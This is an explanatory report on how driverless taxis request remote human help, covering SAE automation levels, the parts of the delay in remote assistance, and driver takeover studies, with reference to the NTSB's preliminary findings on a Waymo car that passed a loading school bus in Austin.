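# How passengers and remote operators understand driverless cars, and what delays in remote help do

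## How does a driverless car ask a person for help?

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Hardware and software called the automated driving system (ADS) steer and brake the car and monitor the road. The passengers cannot take over from the ADS. When the ADS cannot interpret a scene with confidence, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request over a wireless network to a remote operator, a person who advises or drives driverless cars from a distance.

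How well a request for help works depends partly on what passengers and remote operators know. Passengers can see the street but can tell little about what the software is doing. The remote operator has camera images and a question, and has to make sense of a scene without having watched it develop.

Much of the public detail about remote help comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The other letters came from Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week and over 3,000 vehicles in six US cities. The letters are the companies' own accounts of their systems, and several companies withheld figures as trade secrets.

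### Level 3 and Level 4

J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It defines the levels using a few terms. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, and noticing things and responding to them. It doesn't include choosing a destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as area, weather and time of day, for which engineers designed the system. Fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves those conditions.

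SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the level of driving automation on the roles the design gives the person and the machine, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver.

At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task, but a person has to stay ready to take it back, which is called a takeover. When the car is about to leave its design conditions, or a relevant fault appears, the ADS issues a request to intervene and disengages an appropriate time afterwards, according to *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary by the law firm Simmons Wavelength. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane, an example given in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*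 (2021), the international counterpart of J3016.

At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its set conditions. The ADS handles the fallback and brings the car to a stop, even after a complete power failure. In California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for trials, a passenger may summon a car or enter a destination but does not monitor or drive it.

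Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the design relies on the person to respond. Alerts alone do not separate the levels cleanly, because the 2021 revision of J3016 allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the car at Level 4, as SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2021), noted.

A Level 4 car must manage its own fallback, so its safety should not depend on a remote operator answering. Interiano said Aurora formally requires a truck to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responds to its request for whatever reason.

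### Remote assistance and remote driving

J3016 defines remote assistance as a person elsewhere providing "information or advice to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation" in response to an event. It is meant to let the trip continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS keeps driving and decides whether to act on the advice. In remote driving, a person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating.

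BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance more broadly than J3016, whose definition covers only advice to the vehicle. BSI's definition also covers information for the car's occupants and other road users.

In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by where the human input enters the car's software, which they divide into sense, plan and act stages. The person is assisting if the input enters at the sense or plan stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators at the act stage. The distinction does not depend on the operator's equipment. In their example, an ADS has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator turns a steering wheel or presses a pedal to show how he or she would treat it. This is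 still assistance if the software only extracts the message "safe to drive over".

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists several forms of assistance: perception modification (correcting how the automated driving system, or ADS, has classified something), collaborative path planning (choosing a route with the ADS), waypoint guidance (placing points for the car to pass through) and trajectory guidance (specifying the car's movement in more detail).

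Six of the seven companies told Markey that their operators do not drive cars remotely. Tesla allows it as a last resort. An operator may take direct control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Whether this counts as remote driving under the test that Shi and colleagues propose would depend on which part of the software receives the prompt, and Waymo's description does not make that clear.

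In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the distinction makes it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. He points out that operators may have to decide what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape is a person, whether a car may cross into the opposing lane, or whether it is safe to move after a crash. He thinks the important question is whether the operator's decision can cause harm. He cites a January 2024 incident in which a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell. His argument seems right as far as it goes, because the J3016 terms establish who performs the driving task, and a person can contribute to a crash without performing it.

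### The minimal risk condition

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car should reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 and the California rules both describe this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The movement that takes the car there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Even the "minimal risk" available may be higher than people would accept, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. They also note that J3016 treats stopping in lane as a failure mitigation strategy rather than as achieving a minimal risk condition. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times,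 this fallback could be unsafe.

Brettin and colleagues use a construction site to illustrate a problem with remote help. A car reaches roadworks outside its design conditions, calls a remote operator, drives through with guidance and then continues alone. If the connection fails halfway, the automated driving system is left in a place it wasn't designed for, and it may not be able to perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. They would therefore permit remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out such a manoeuvre on its own.

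### One request, step by step

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a single request for help in unusual detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The request came from an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. Waymo classes the car's automated driving system (ADS) as Level 4. The NTSB's findings are preliminary.

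The process starts when the automated driving system (ADS) is uncertain what to do. In Austin, the car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The next steps depend on the ADS detecting that it needs help and waiting for it. Koopman gives the counterexample of a Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car alerted the operations centre but began to pull over before anyone replied, with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

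A driverless car does not always stop when it asks for help. Motional's cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they send a request. Waymo's ADS also sends requests as an extra check when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps driving while it waits. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium's best-practice guide, discusses requests in connection with circumstances the ADS was not designed to handle, in which it is designed to reach a minimal risk condition.

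Next, the car sends its question. In Austin the prompt was "is this a school bus with active signals?" A Motional car sends information about the situation and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. The car has to compress and transmit its camera data, and the operator's workstation has to decode them. Transmission delay, the time data take to travel between car and operator, first arises here.

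Waymo's system then matches the request with an available operator certified for that type of question, and Tesla's internal software assigns requests from a queue. If every suitable operator is busy, the request waits. This wait, called queueing delay, depends more on staffing and demand than on the network.

Once connected, the operator has to look, understand, decide and enter an answer. The time this takes is the operator response time. In Austin an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The answer then travels back to the car, which adds transmission delay in the other direction. Put together:

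Total delay = transmission delay (out and back) + queueing delay + operator response time

Companies do not always mean the same thing by "latency" and "delay". Waymo uses "latency" only for transmission, which takes a fraction of a second, and says the average time from request to response is "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for worst cases, but Waymo gave no worst-case total. Nuro reported a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds, which presumably covers only the connection, since a person could hardly study a scene and answer that quickly.

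Finally, the ADS checks the answer against current conditions. May Mobility says its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Zoox says its car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the operator's pictures were out of date. Waymo also says its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an operator answers.

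In Austin, the onboard check did not help. After the operator answered "No", the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Onboard checks may work better against some errors than others. Sensors can detect a cyclist in a proposed path, but they offer weaker protection when the operator wrongly answers a question that the software could not settle.

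### What each person can see

What remote operators can see and hear differs between companies. Zoox gives its operators a tool that shows the sights and sounds the ADS detects and the actions it plans. Motional's operators have the exterior cameras and sensors but no interior cameras or cabin audio. Some requests at Waymo concern whether the car is occupied or clean, which implies that operators have some view of the interior. Tesla's operators can talk with riders over two-way audio when a rider requests help.

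Markey asked the companies about operators, and they wrote little about what riders see. The passenger column below is therefore inferred from what anyone in the cabin could observe, assuming no screen or voice explains the stop.

| Step | Delay | Remote operator | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS registers doubt and the car slows or stops | None yet | Usually no view of this car | A change of speed and the street outside |
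| The car sends its question and video | Transmission | No view until the data arrive | A slow or stationary car |
| The request waits for a free operator | Queueing | An entry in a queue, at most | No change |
| The operator studies the scene and answers | Operator response | Camera views, the question and sometimes a proposed path | No change, though traffic outside may move |
| The answer travels to the car | Transmission | Pictures slightly older than the scene | No change |
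| The ADS checks the answer, then acts or refuses | After the total delay has ended | The car moving or staying put, if the session is still open | The car moving off, waiting longer or pulling over |

The passenger can wait longer than the total delay, because a car that receives its answer promptly may still need a gap in traffic before acting on it.

### Situation awareness and mode awareness

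Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator in Austin had to notice the bus, its lights and its stop arms; recognise that the bus was loading and that traffic had to stay stopped; and anticipate that children might cross the road. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the operator missed the signals or saw and misread them. The prompt covered only the bus and its signals, not what might happen if the car moved.

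Mode awareness means knowing which state an automated system is in, who or what is in control, and what the system will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods developed the idea through work on automated aircraft cockpits, where pilots could lose track of what the automation was doing. Suppose a robotaxi halts beside some traffic cones. A passenger sees the cones and the street clearly but wrongly concludes that the car has broken down, so she unfastens her seat belt and gathers her bags. The ADS is waiting for an answer and will drive on when it comes.

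An ISO standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles includes a model of the transitions between automated, remote-assisted and remotely driven operation (ISO, 2025). Passengers may not be able to tell from the car's motion which of these modes it is in.

### Inside a stopped car

A passenger in a stationary robotaxi may be unable to distinguish at least four states:

- The car is waiting for traffic. The ADS has no need of help and will move when the road clears. No remote operator need be aware of the stop.
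- The car is waiting for an answer. It will move when advice arrives and passes the onboard check, or when the ADS resolves the question itself.
- The car has pulled over for a fault or after a collision. The trip may be over, and Motional, for one, may send staff to a car that its operators cannot help remotely. KPMG (2024), a consultancy, describes specialists who speak to passengers in such cases through speakers or displays in the car.
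- The car is out of contact. Nobody can send it advice. Motional's ADS should then move to a safe position or hold one, and Waymo's can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

These states call for different responses from the passenger, from sitting still to trying to reach someone outside the car. The car can also go from one state to another without moving. If it loses its connection while waiting for an answer and is already in a safe position, it may stay where it is. A wait of a few seconds then becomes one of unknown length, but the passenger sees no change out of the window.

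## What do studies of drivers taking over from automation show?

Most research on how people respond to requests from automated cars has studied people sitting behind a steering wheel. It covers Level 2 cars, in which the driver must watch the road throughout, and Level 3 cars. The results do not apply directly to robotaxi passengers or remote operators. But a remote operator who opens a request, like a driver who looks up from a newspaper, has to make a decision about a scene that developed while they were not watching.

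### The standard experiment

In most takeover experiments, the participant sits in a driving simulator and reads, plays a game or does a memory test while the simulated car drives itself. An alarm then sounds, usually because the car is approaching something it cannot handle, and the participant has to take over. Researchers record when the participant first steers or brakes, and how well he or she drives afterwards.

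Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, ran a typical takeover experiment with 57 drivers. They used a stationary simulator with a seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. Participants travelled along a two-lane motorway while doing a memory task. They watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier one. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each session, three beeps and a text alert signalled that they should take over because a crash blocked the road seven seconds ahead. They had to take control, change lanes to pass the crash and hand control back. Each participant did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the memory task.

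The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car reaches its limit, such as a collision. It was seven seconds in this experiment. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume control after the request. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the person then drives. Researchers judge it from measures such as hard braking, lane position and closeness to a collision, and sometimes from drivers' own ratings.

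Takeover time depends on what counts as resuming control, so the same driver could get different times in different laboratories. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers interpret the international definition in two ways. Some measure until the driver puts a hand on the wheel or presses a button, while others measure until the first deliberate input, commonly a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, used thresholds of 1 degree and 1%.

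### How quickly do drivers respond?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

The extremes came from very different tasks. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a prominent red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and participants took almost 20 seconds, though they presumably could have responded sooner. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

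Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the one thing that changed. The table gives the average differences. The rows on closed eyes, other traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are each based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in the experiment | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
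| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert with sound or vibration, instead of a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

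Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took over, which is surprising because people process information more slowly as they get older. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

The overall average partly reflects practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver who gets a request after months of uneventful trips may be slower. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they were.

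Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite a set of 1,143 takeovers on real roads from four vehicle manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The drivers may account for some of this difference. If they were trained test drivers watching the road, as is usual in manufacturers' trials, they had a much easier job than someone reading. Zhang and colleagues point out that people in a simulator may feel little risk and so have less reason to hurry. They think the effects may still go in the same direction on real roads, even if the times differ.

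Drivers take much longer when nothing urgent is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Because the drivers had no reason to rush, they may have been able to take over safely much sooner, although the article describes these as the times they "needed".

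### How much time should the car allow?

A time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for many others. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and crashes are more likely to involve drivers in the tail than those near the average. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also tended to have a wider spread of times, with a correlation of 0.82. They say their analysis cannot establish what time budget would be safe, partly because an accident may involve an extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

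Drivers use some of any extra time they get. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues report the mean takeover times for the most common time budgets in that review. The final column is the difference between the budget and the mean.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left for the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
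| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

By this measure, drivers given four seconds did almost no better on average than drivers given three, although they may have used the extra second to look around. The figures come from different experiments, so the time budget may not be the only reason for the differences.

Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcome in their review as an inverted U. With very little time, drivers tend to overreact by braking or steering hard. Outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs. If the request comes much too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm or become less alert. The review proposes that cars should set the budget for each takeover separately:

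Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time for a safer and more comfortable takeover. This is sensible in principle, but the car would have to predict how long a particular person will take in a particular situation, and the studies in the review show how much that varies. The inverted U is also a qualitative pattern, so it does not give the number of seconds at which more time starts to do harm.

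Some cars on sale or in testing give drivers far less warning than laboratory studies do. In the real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one vehicle issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Few of the drivers in the simulator studies could have responded in time, so a driver in those cars would have to notice the problem without relying on the alert.

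### Why hands reach the wheel before the driver understands the scene

Liang and colleagues cite research in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready changed little between scenarios, perhaps because these movements are largely reflexive. To understand the scene, however, the driver has to find the other vehicles, judge their speeds, work out why the car requested help and anticipate which gaps will stay open, and a beep gives no information about any of these things.

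Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and process the alert. But a driver can recognise an alert without knowing anything about the traffic.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data on how 37 drivers in a moving simulator controlled the car after taking over from automation on a virtual motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of automated driving. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. Drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds after the first handover. The number of corrections then rose sharply and the car's position in the lane became more variable. Both settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. A study that stopped measuring at the first steering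 input would have missed nearly all of these changes.

These drivers had already been in two earlier studies with the same simulator, so newcomers might take longer to settle. Steering is also only indirect evidence of understanding. Someone can hold a steady course on an empty motorway without noticing much, and a driver who understands the traffic may need time to get used to the wheel again.

A driver may also react quickly and then do nothing more. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, but did nothing else to prevent a collision. The same article cites researchers who found that drivers in some situations had almost no chance of regaining stable control, and who recommended that the car stop automatically without issuing a request.

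Other researchers have tried to measure understanding more directly. The simulator study in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared, and compared them with people who had been driving all along. This is a stricter measure than the first movement of the wheel, because the driver has to regain the awareness of someone who never stopped driving. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) studied the same question in the laboratory in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* presents a numerical model that predicts situation awareness from the time since the handover, which the researchers checked against data from people who watched animated clips of automated driving. Because these participants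 were looking at a screen, they were more like remote operators in this respect than most participants in takeover studies.

A driver's awareness of the situation and ability to cope with it may affect different parts of a takeover. In a simulator study, Liang and colleagues used eye tracking and questionnaires to measure situation awareness and what they call spare capacity, meaning a driver's capability minus the demands of the task. Using data from 466 usable takeovers, they trained statistical models to predict how each one went. Higher situation awareness went with faster responses, especially reflexive ones, but spare capacity had a larger overall influence on takeover quality. A driver may therefore respond promptly and still drive badly because there is too much to do at once.

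One reason for caution about this result is that drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover, and someone who had just narrowly avoided a crash might remember having been less aware or under more strain. Also, the models show which measures help predict performance, but those measures don't necessarily affect it.

Azimi and colleagues found that the type of hazard affected drivers' responses more than distraction did. They put 38 drivers in a simulator and presented either a pedestrian who unexpectedly entered the road or a stationary crashed vehicle. The drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. According to the statistical model, drivers with no other task took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to clear the crash. They also braked harder on average for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor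 the memory task significantly changed the time taken to clear the hazards.

This is consistent with the evidence that distraction slows drivers down, because Azimi and colleagues timed the takeover from the driver's first input. Their measure leaves out the period before it, when a distracted driver is still looking up. The pedestrian also walked through the scene and stopped in the road, which could make the manoeuvre longer however ready the driver was. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants rated the takeovers as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task. The experiment suggests that a measure of the person alone will not predict how a takeover goes, but it does not show that distraction is harmless.

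### The out-of-the-loop problem

When people supervising automation have to take control, they tend to respond more slowly and less effectively than people who have been doing the work themselves. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and they knew about it long before automated cars.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator must then handle the hardest situations with skills that have faded from lack of use and without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

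Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who only watch a system make decisions seem to retain less about the situation than people who decide for themselves, even when both have the same information.

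Researchers risk using "out of the loop" as a label for any poor takeover. If slow responses are the only evidence that drivers were out of the loop, the concept cannot explain why they were slow. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, said the concept needed a sound theoretical basis because researchers so often use it to explain how safely drivers resume control. In a later doctoral thesis, Louw took drivers progressively further out of the loop, partly by varying how engaged they were in another task. This approach is better because the experimenter sets the degree of disengagement before seeing how the driver performs.

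### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when someone acts on a mistaken belief about which state an automated system is in.

A well-known aviation example is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three people. The NTSB found that the pilot flying had moved the thrust levers to idle during the approach, which put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold". He expected the autothrottle to maintain speed, but it does not control speed in that mode, and the aircraft became too slow and too low. The weather was clear, but the crew could not tell from their view of the runway that the autothrottle was not controlling speed.

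In a simulator study, Liang and colleagues discarded 16 of 513 takeovers because participants had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched the driving mode. Forgetting the button is a minor example of how a driver's actions can fail to match the car's mode. Someone who starts to steer without pressing it may believe that the car is in manual mode when it is still in automated mode. However, the researchers did not report whether these participants were actually confused, and forgetting a button in an unfamiliar simulator is hardly surprising.

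Drivers seem to do better when they can predict a handover. Merat and colleagues reported better overall control when the automation switched off on a fixed schedule than when it switched off because the driver was looking away. Drivers in the fixed condition kept up their speed better and made more steering corrections, which the researchers interpreted as more active control. How well drivers held their lane position did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Drivers in the other condition were both surprised and inattentive, so the comparison does not separate the effect of predictability from that of attention.

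By the third time the automation switched off for inattention, around half of the drivers had learned to keep it on by facing the road.

### A seated driver and a remote operator

The comparison below is with a remote operator who gives advice, except where it mentions remote driving. The last column is an inference from the takeover studies, none of which included remote operators.

| Feature | Seated driver | Remote operator | What might carry over |
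|---|---|---|---|
| Motion cues | Feels a real car brake and turn, but not a fixed simulator | Feels nothing | Speed of the first response probably changes little. The effect on judgements about the car's movement is untested |
| Field of view | Windscreen, windows and mirrors, with a turn of the head | Camera images on screens, sometimes with other sensor data | Traffic probably adds to the time needed. How the search differs on screens is untested |
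| The preceding minutes | Was in the car, though perhaps not watching | Usually had no view of this car | The need for time to build up awareness. The cost of having missed everything is untested |
| Personal risk | Could be hurt on a real road, but not in a simulator | Cannot be hurt by the car | Simulator results may be a better match than results from real roads |
| Whether the car has stopped | Usually moving, with a limited time budget | Often stationary or slow, but sometimes still driving | People probably take longer when they have longer. Figures for steering do not apply to advice |

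The effects of alerts and practice seem likely to carry over to remote operators. An operator who is looking elsewhere will presumably notice a sound sooner than a silent message, as drivers do. Operators also expect requests and answer many of them, and drivers took over faster when they expected a request or had answered earlier ones. However, participants in an experiment often repeat very similar scenarios, whereas an operator's next request may come from a different street with a different problem. Practice could make operators faster at using the screen but not at understanding an unfamiliar junction.

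Motion seems to have little effect on how quickly drivers first respond. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, takeover time averaged 2.57 seconds in moving simulators and real cars, and 2.67 seconds in basic desktop simulators. Simulator realism did not significantly predict takeover time. These figures do not measure whether people judge speed or braking correctly without motion cues, which would matter more for remote driving than for remote advice.

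None of the experiments described here compared people who had been in the car with people who joined at the moment of the request, so they give no estimate of how many seconds a remote operator loses by not having been there. A driver who has spent ten minutes reading still knows roughly where the car is, what the weather is like and whether the traffic has been heavy, and may have felt the car brake just before the alarm. A remote operator has to get all of this from the screen or do without it. The term "out of the loop" does not fit the operator very well, because it describes someone who has drifted away from a task, and the operator was never involved with this car. The operators in Bainbridge's control rooms are a closer comparison, but they could spend a quarter of an hour catching up.

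Unlike a driver on a real road, neither a simulator participant nor a remote operator can be hurt in a crash. Zhang and colleagues' concern that low perceived risk discourages a fast response could therefore apply to operators too. But a study participant has little to lose, while an operator's decision can injure a stranger, and the operator may lose their job over it.

How well these numbers apply to remote operators probably depends most on whether the car has already stopped. In a typical takeover study, the car is heading for a collision and the driver has a few seconds to prevent it. An operator helping a robotaxi that has stopped safely has no such deadline, although traffic may be building up behind the car. In the meta-analysis, drivers took an average of 3.95 seconds to take over in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in high-urgency ones. Operators helping a stationary car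 may similarly look for longer before they answer, which would lengthen the operator response time but could be worthwhile. The 35 to 40 seconds that drivers took to settle their steering has no direct equivalent when the automated driving system keeps control of the car. It could be relevant to remote driving, but Merat and colleagues measured it at motorway speeds, far above the limit that Tesla sets for its remote drivers.

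Just as a driver can put a hand on the wheel before understanding the situation, a remote operator can select an answer on the screen before understanding it, particularly if answering takes a single click. A driver who steers badly at first is still watching the road and can correct the mistake a moment later, but an operator's answer may end the session, and there might then be no chance to notice the mistake.

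## What must a remote operator know before answering?

A remote operator usually joins after an event has begun. To answer well, the operator has to work out what the car has detected, what help it needs, what happened just before the request, and what the car will do in response to each possible answer. The operator can learn some of this by looking at the street, but will find few clues there about the software.

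### Joining in the middle

Camera images show the operator the scene but not how the ADS has interpreted it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes a novelty trailer shaped like a dog. An ADS might classify the trailer as an animal, detect that it is moving too fast for one, and make an emergency stop. The paper also describes how an ADS may apply signs meant for a parallel road to its own road. A person looking at either scene would probably see nothing wrong and wonder why the car had stopped. To correct the error, the operator needs to know how the software has classified the object. Zoox's tool, for example, is meant to show this.

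Operators also have to understand the question, which may be about something ordinary. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, defines an edge case as anything that training did not cover well enough, however common it is. For example, a car must respond differently to a stop sign at a junction, one on a stick and one on the side of a school bus. The software may detect the sign correctly and still need a person to say what it means in that setting.

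The recent past is harder to work out. A lorry that parked an hour ago and one that pulled up five seconds ago to let someone out can look the same in a single picture. A driver who had followed the lorry down the street would know which it was. A remote operator has to infer this or keep watching until it becomes clear.

Finally, the operator needs to know what the answer will lead to. Motional's operators see a proposed plan, so the result of approving it is fairly clear. An operator who is asked a yes-or-no question about an object may not be able to tell what the car will do next, and the two possible mistakes can have very different consequences. Wrongly reporting that a lane is closed may cause a detour, but wrongly reporting that it is open may send the car into a building site.

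Operators may need information after they answer. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described remote driving as a sequence in which the operator connects, assesses the situation, drives past the difficulty, guides the car back to a safe state and monitors it until disconnecting. One expert stressed that the car must notify the operator when self-driving is available again. Giving advice can be much quicker than remote driving. Waymo's letter to Markey describes interactions that typically last only seconds before the operator returns to a general pool, which leaves little time to notice a wrong answer.

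### How well do operators understand remote scenes?

Mutzenich and colleagues expect remote operators to have poorer situation awareness than a driver in the car and to take longer to develop it, because operators know little about what happened beforehand and depend on second-hand information. This is plausible, but they infer it from research on other tasks rather than measuring it. The Psychonomic Society introduced the paper in *How aware are remote operators of autonomous vehicles?* and answered that question with "we don't know".

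The same researchers later showed 10 participants eight videos of driving on motorways, rural roads, residential streets and A roads (*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021). When each video stopped, participants said aloud what was happening and what could happen next. This is a good way to learn what people notice in a video, because the more common method, freezing a scene and asking fixed questions about it, can miss whatever the questions leave out. But the participants did not have to answer a request from a car, so the experiment cannot show how quickly or accurately real operators respond.

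In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) estimates that 10 seconds may be enough for a mentally ready driver to take over on an empty highway, but that a chaotic scene might require 45 seconds or a minute. A remote driver could find taking over harder still without directional sound, the feel of the road or good video at night. These are one specialist's rough estimates. An operator who only has to answer a question about a stationary car may need less time.

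Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" covers tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. It could hide slow answers to difficult questions, or answers that came too quickly. Waymo assesses its operators on both correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when passengers are waiting, but it could discourage operators from taking a second look. The companies presumably have the data to test this, but their letters to Markey give no error rates.

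*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways for a remote operator to guide one or more cars through roadworks that the cars' software could not handle: trajectory guidance, waypoint guidance and path planning. Participants did best with one request at a time. With four, they neglected cars for the longest time on average, and neglect times varied most between participants. Missed requests showed a similar pattern. Trajectory guidance seemed particularly demanding with more than one car, while path planning led to less neglect overall.

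Waymo says it matches each request to one available operator, which should avoid much of this problem. But the operator still moves between unfamiliar streets, and *Introducing ROADS* was not designed to measure how much understanding is lost in such switches.

Mutzenich warns that designers must weigh the benefits of giving operators more information against the work of taking it in. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists workload, complacency and overtrust in automation as factors in how well people operate unmanned systems. Overtrust could be a particular problem when an operator believes that the ADS will catch any mistake. The operator may then check less carefully, even though the ADS depends on the operator's answer because it could not resolve the question itself.

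### The school bus in Austin

In the best-documented case of a wrong answer, a remote operator's "No" led a Waymo car to pass a loading school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, it was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane.

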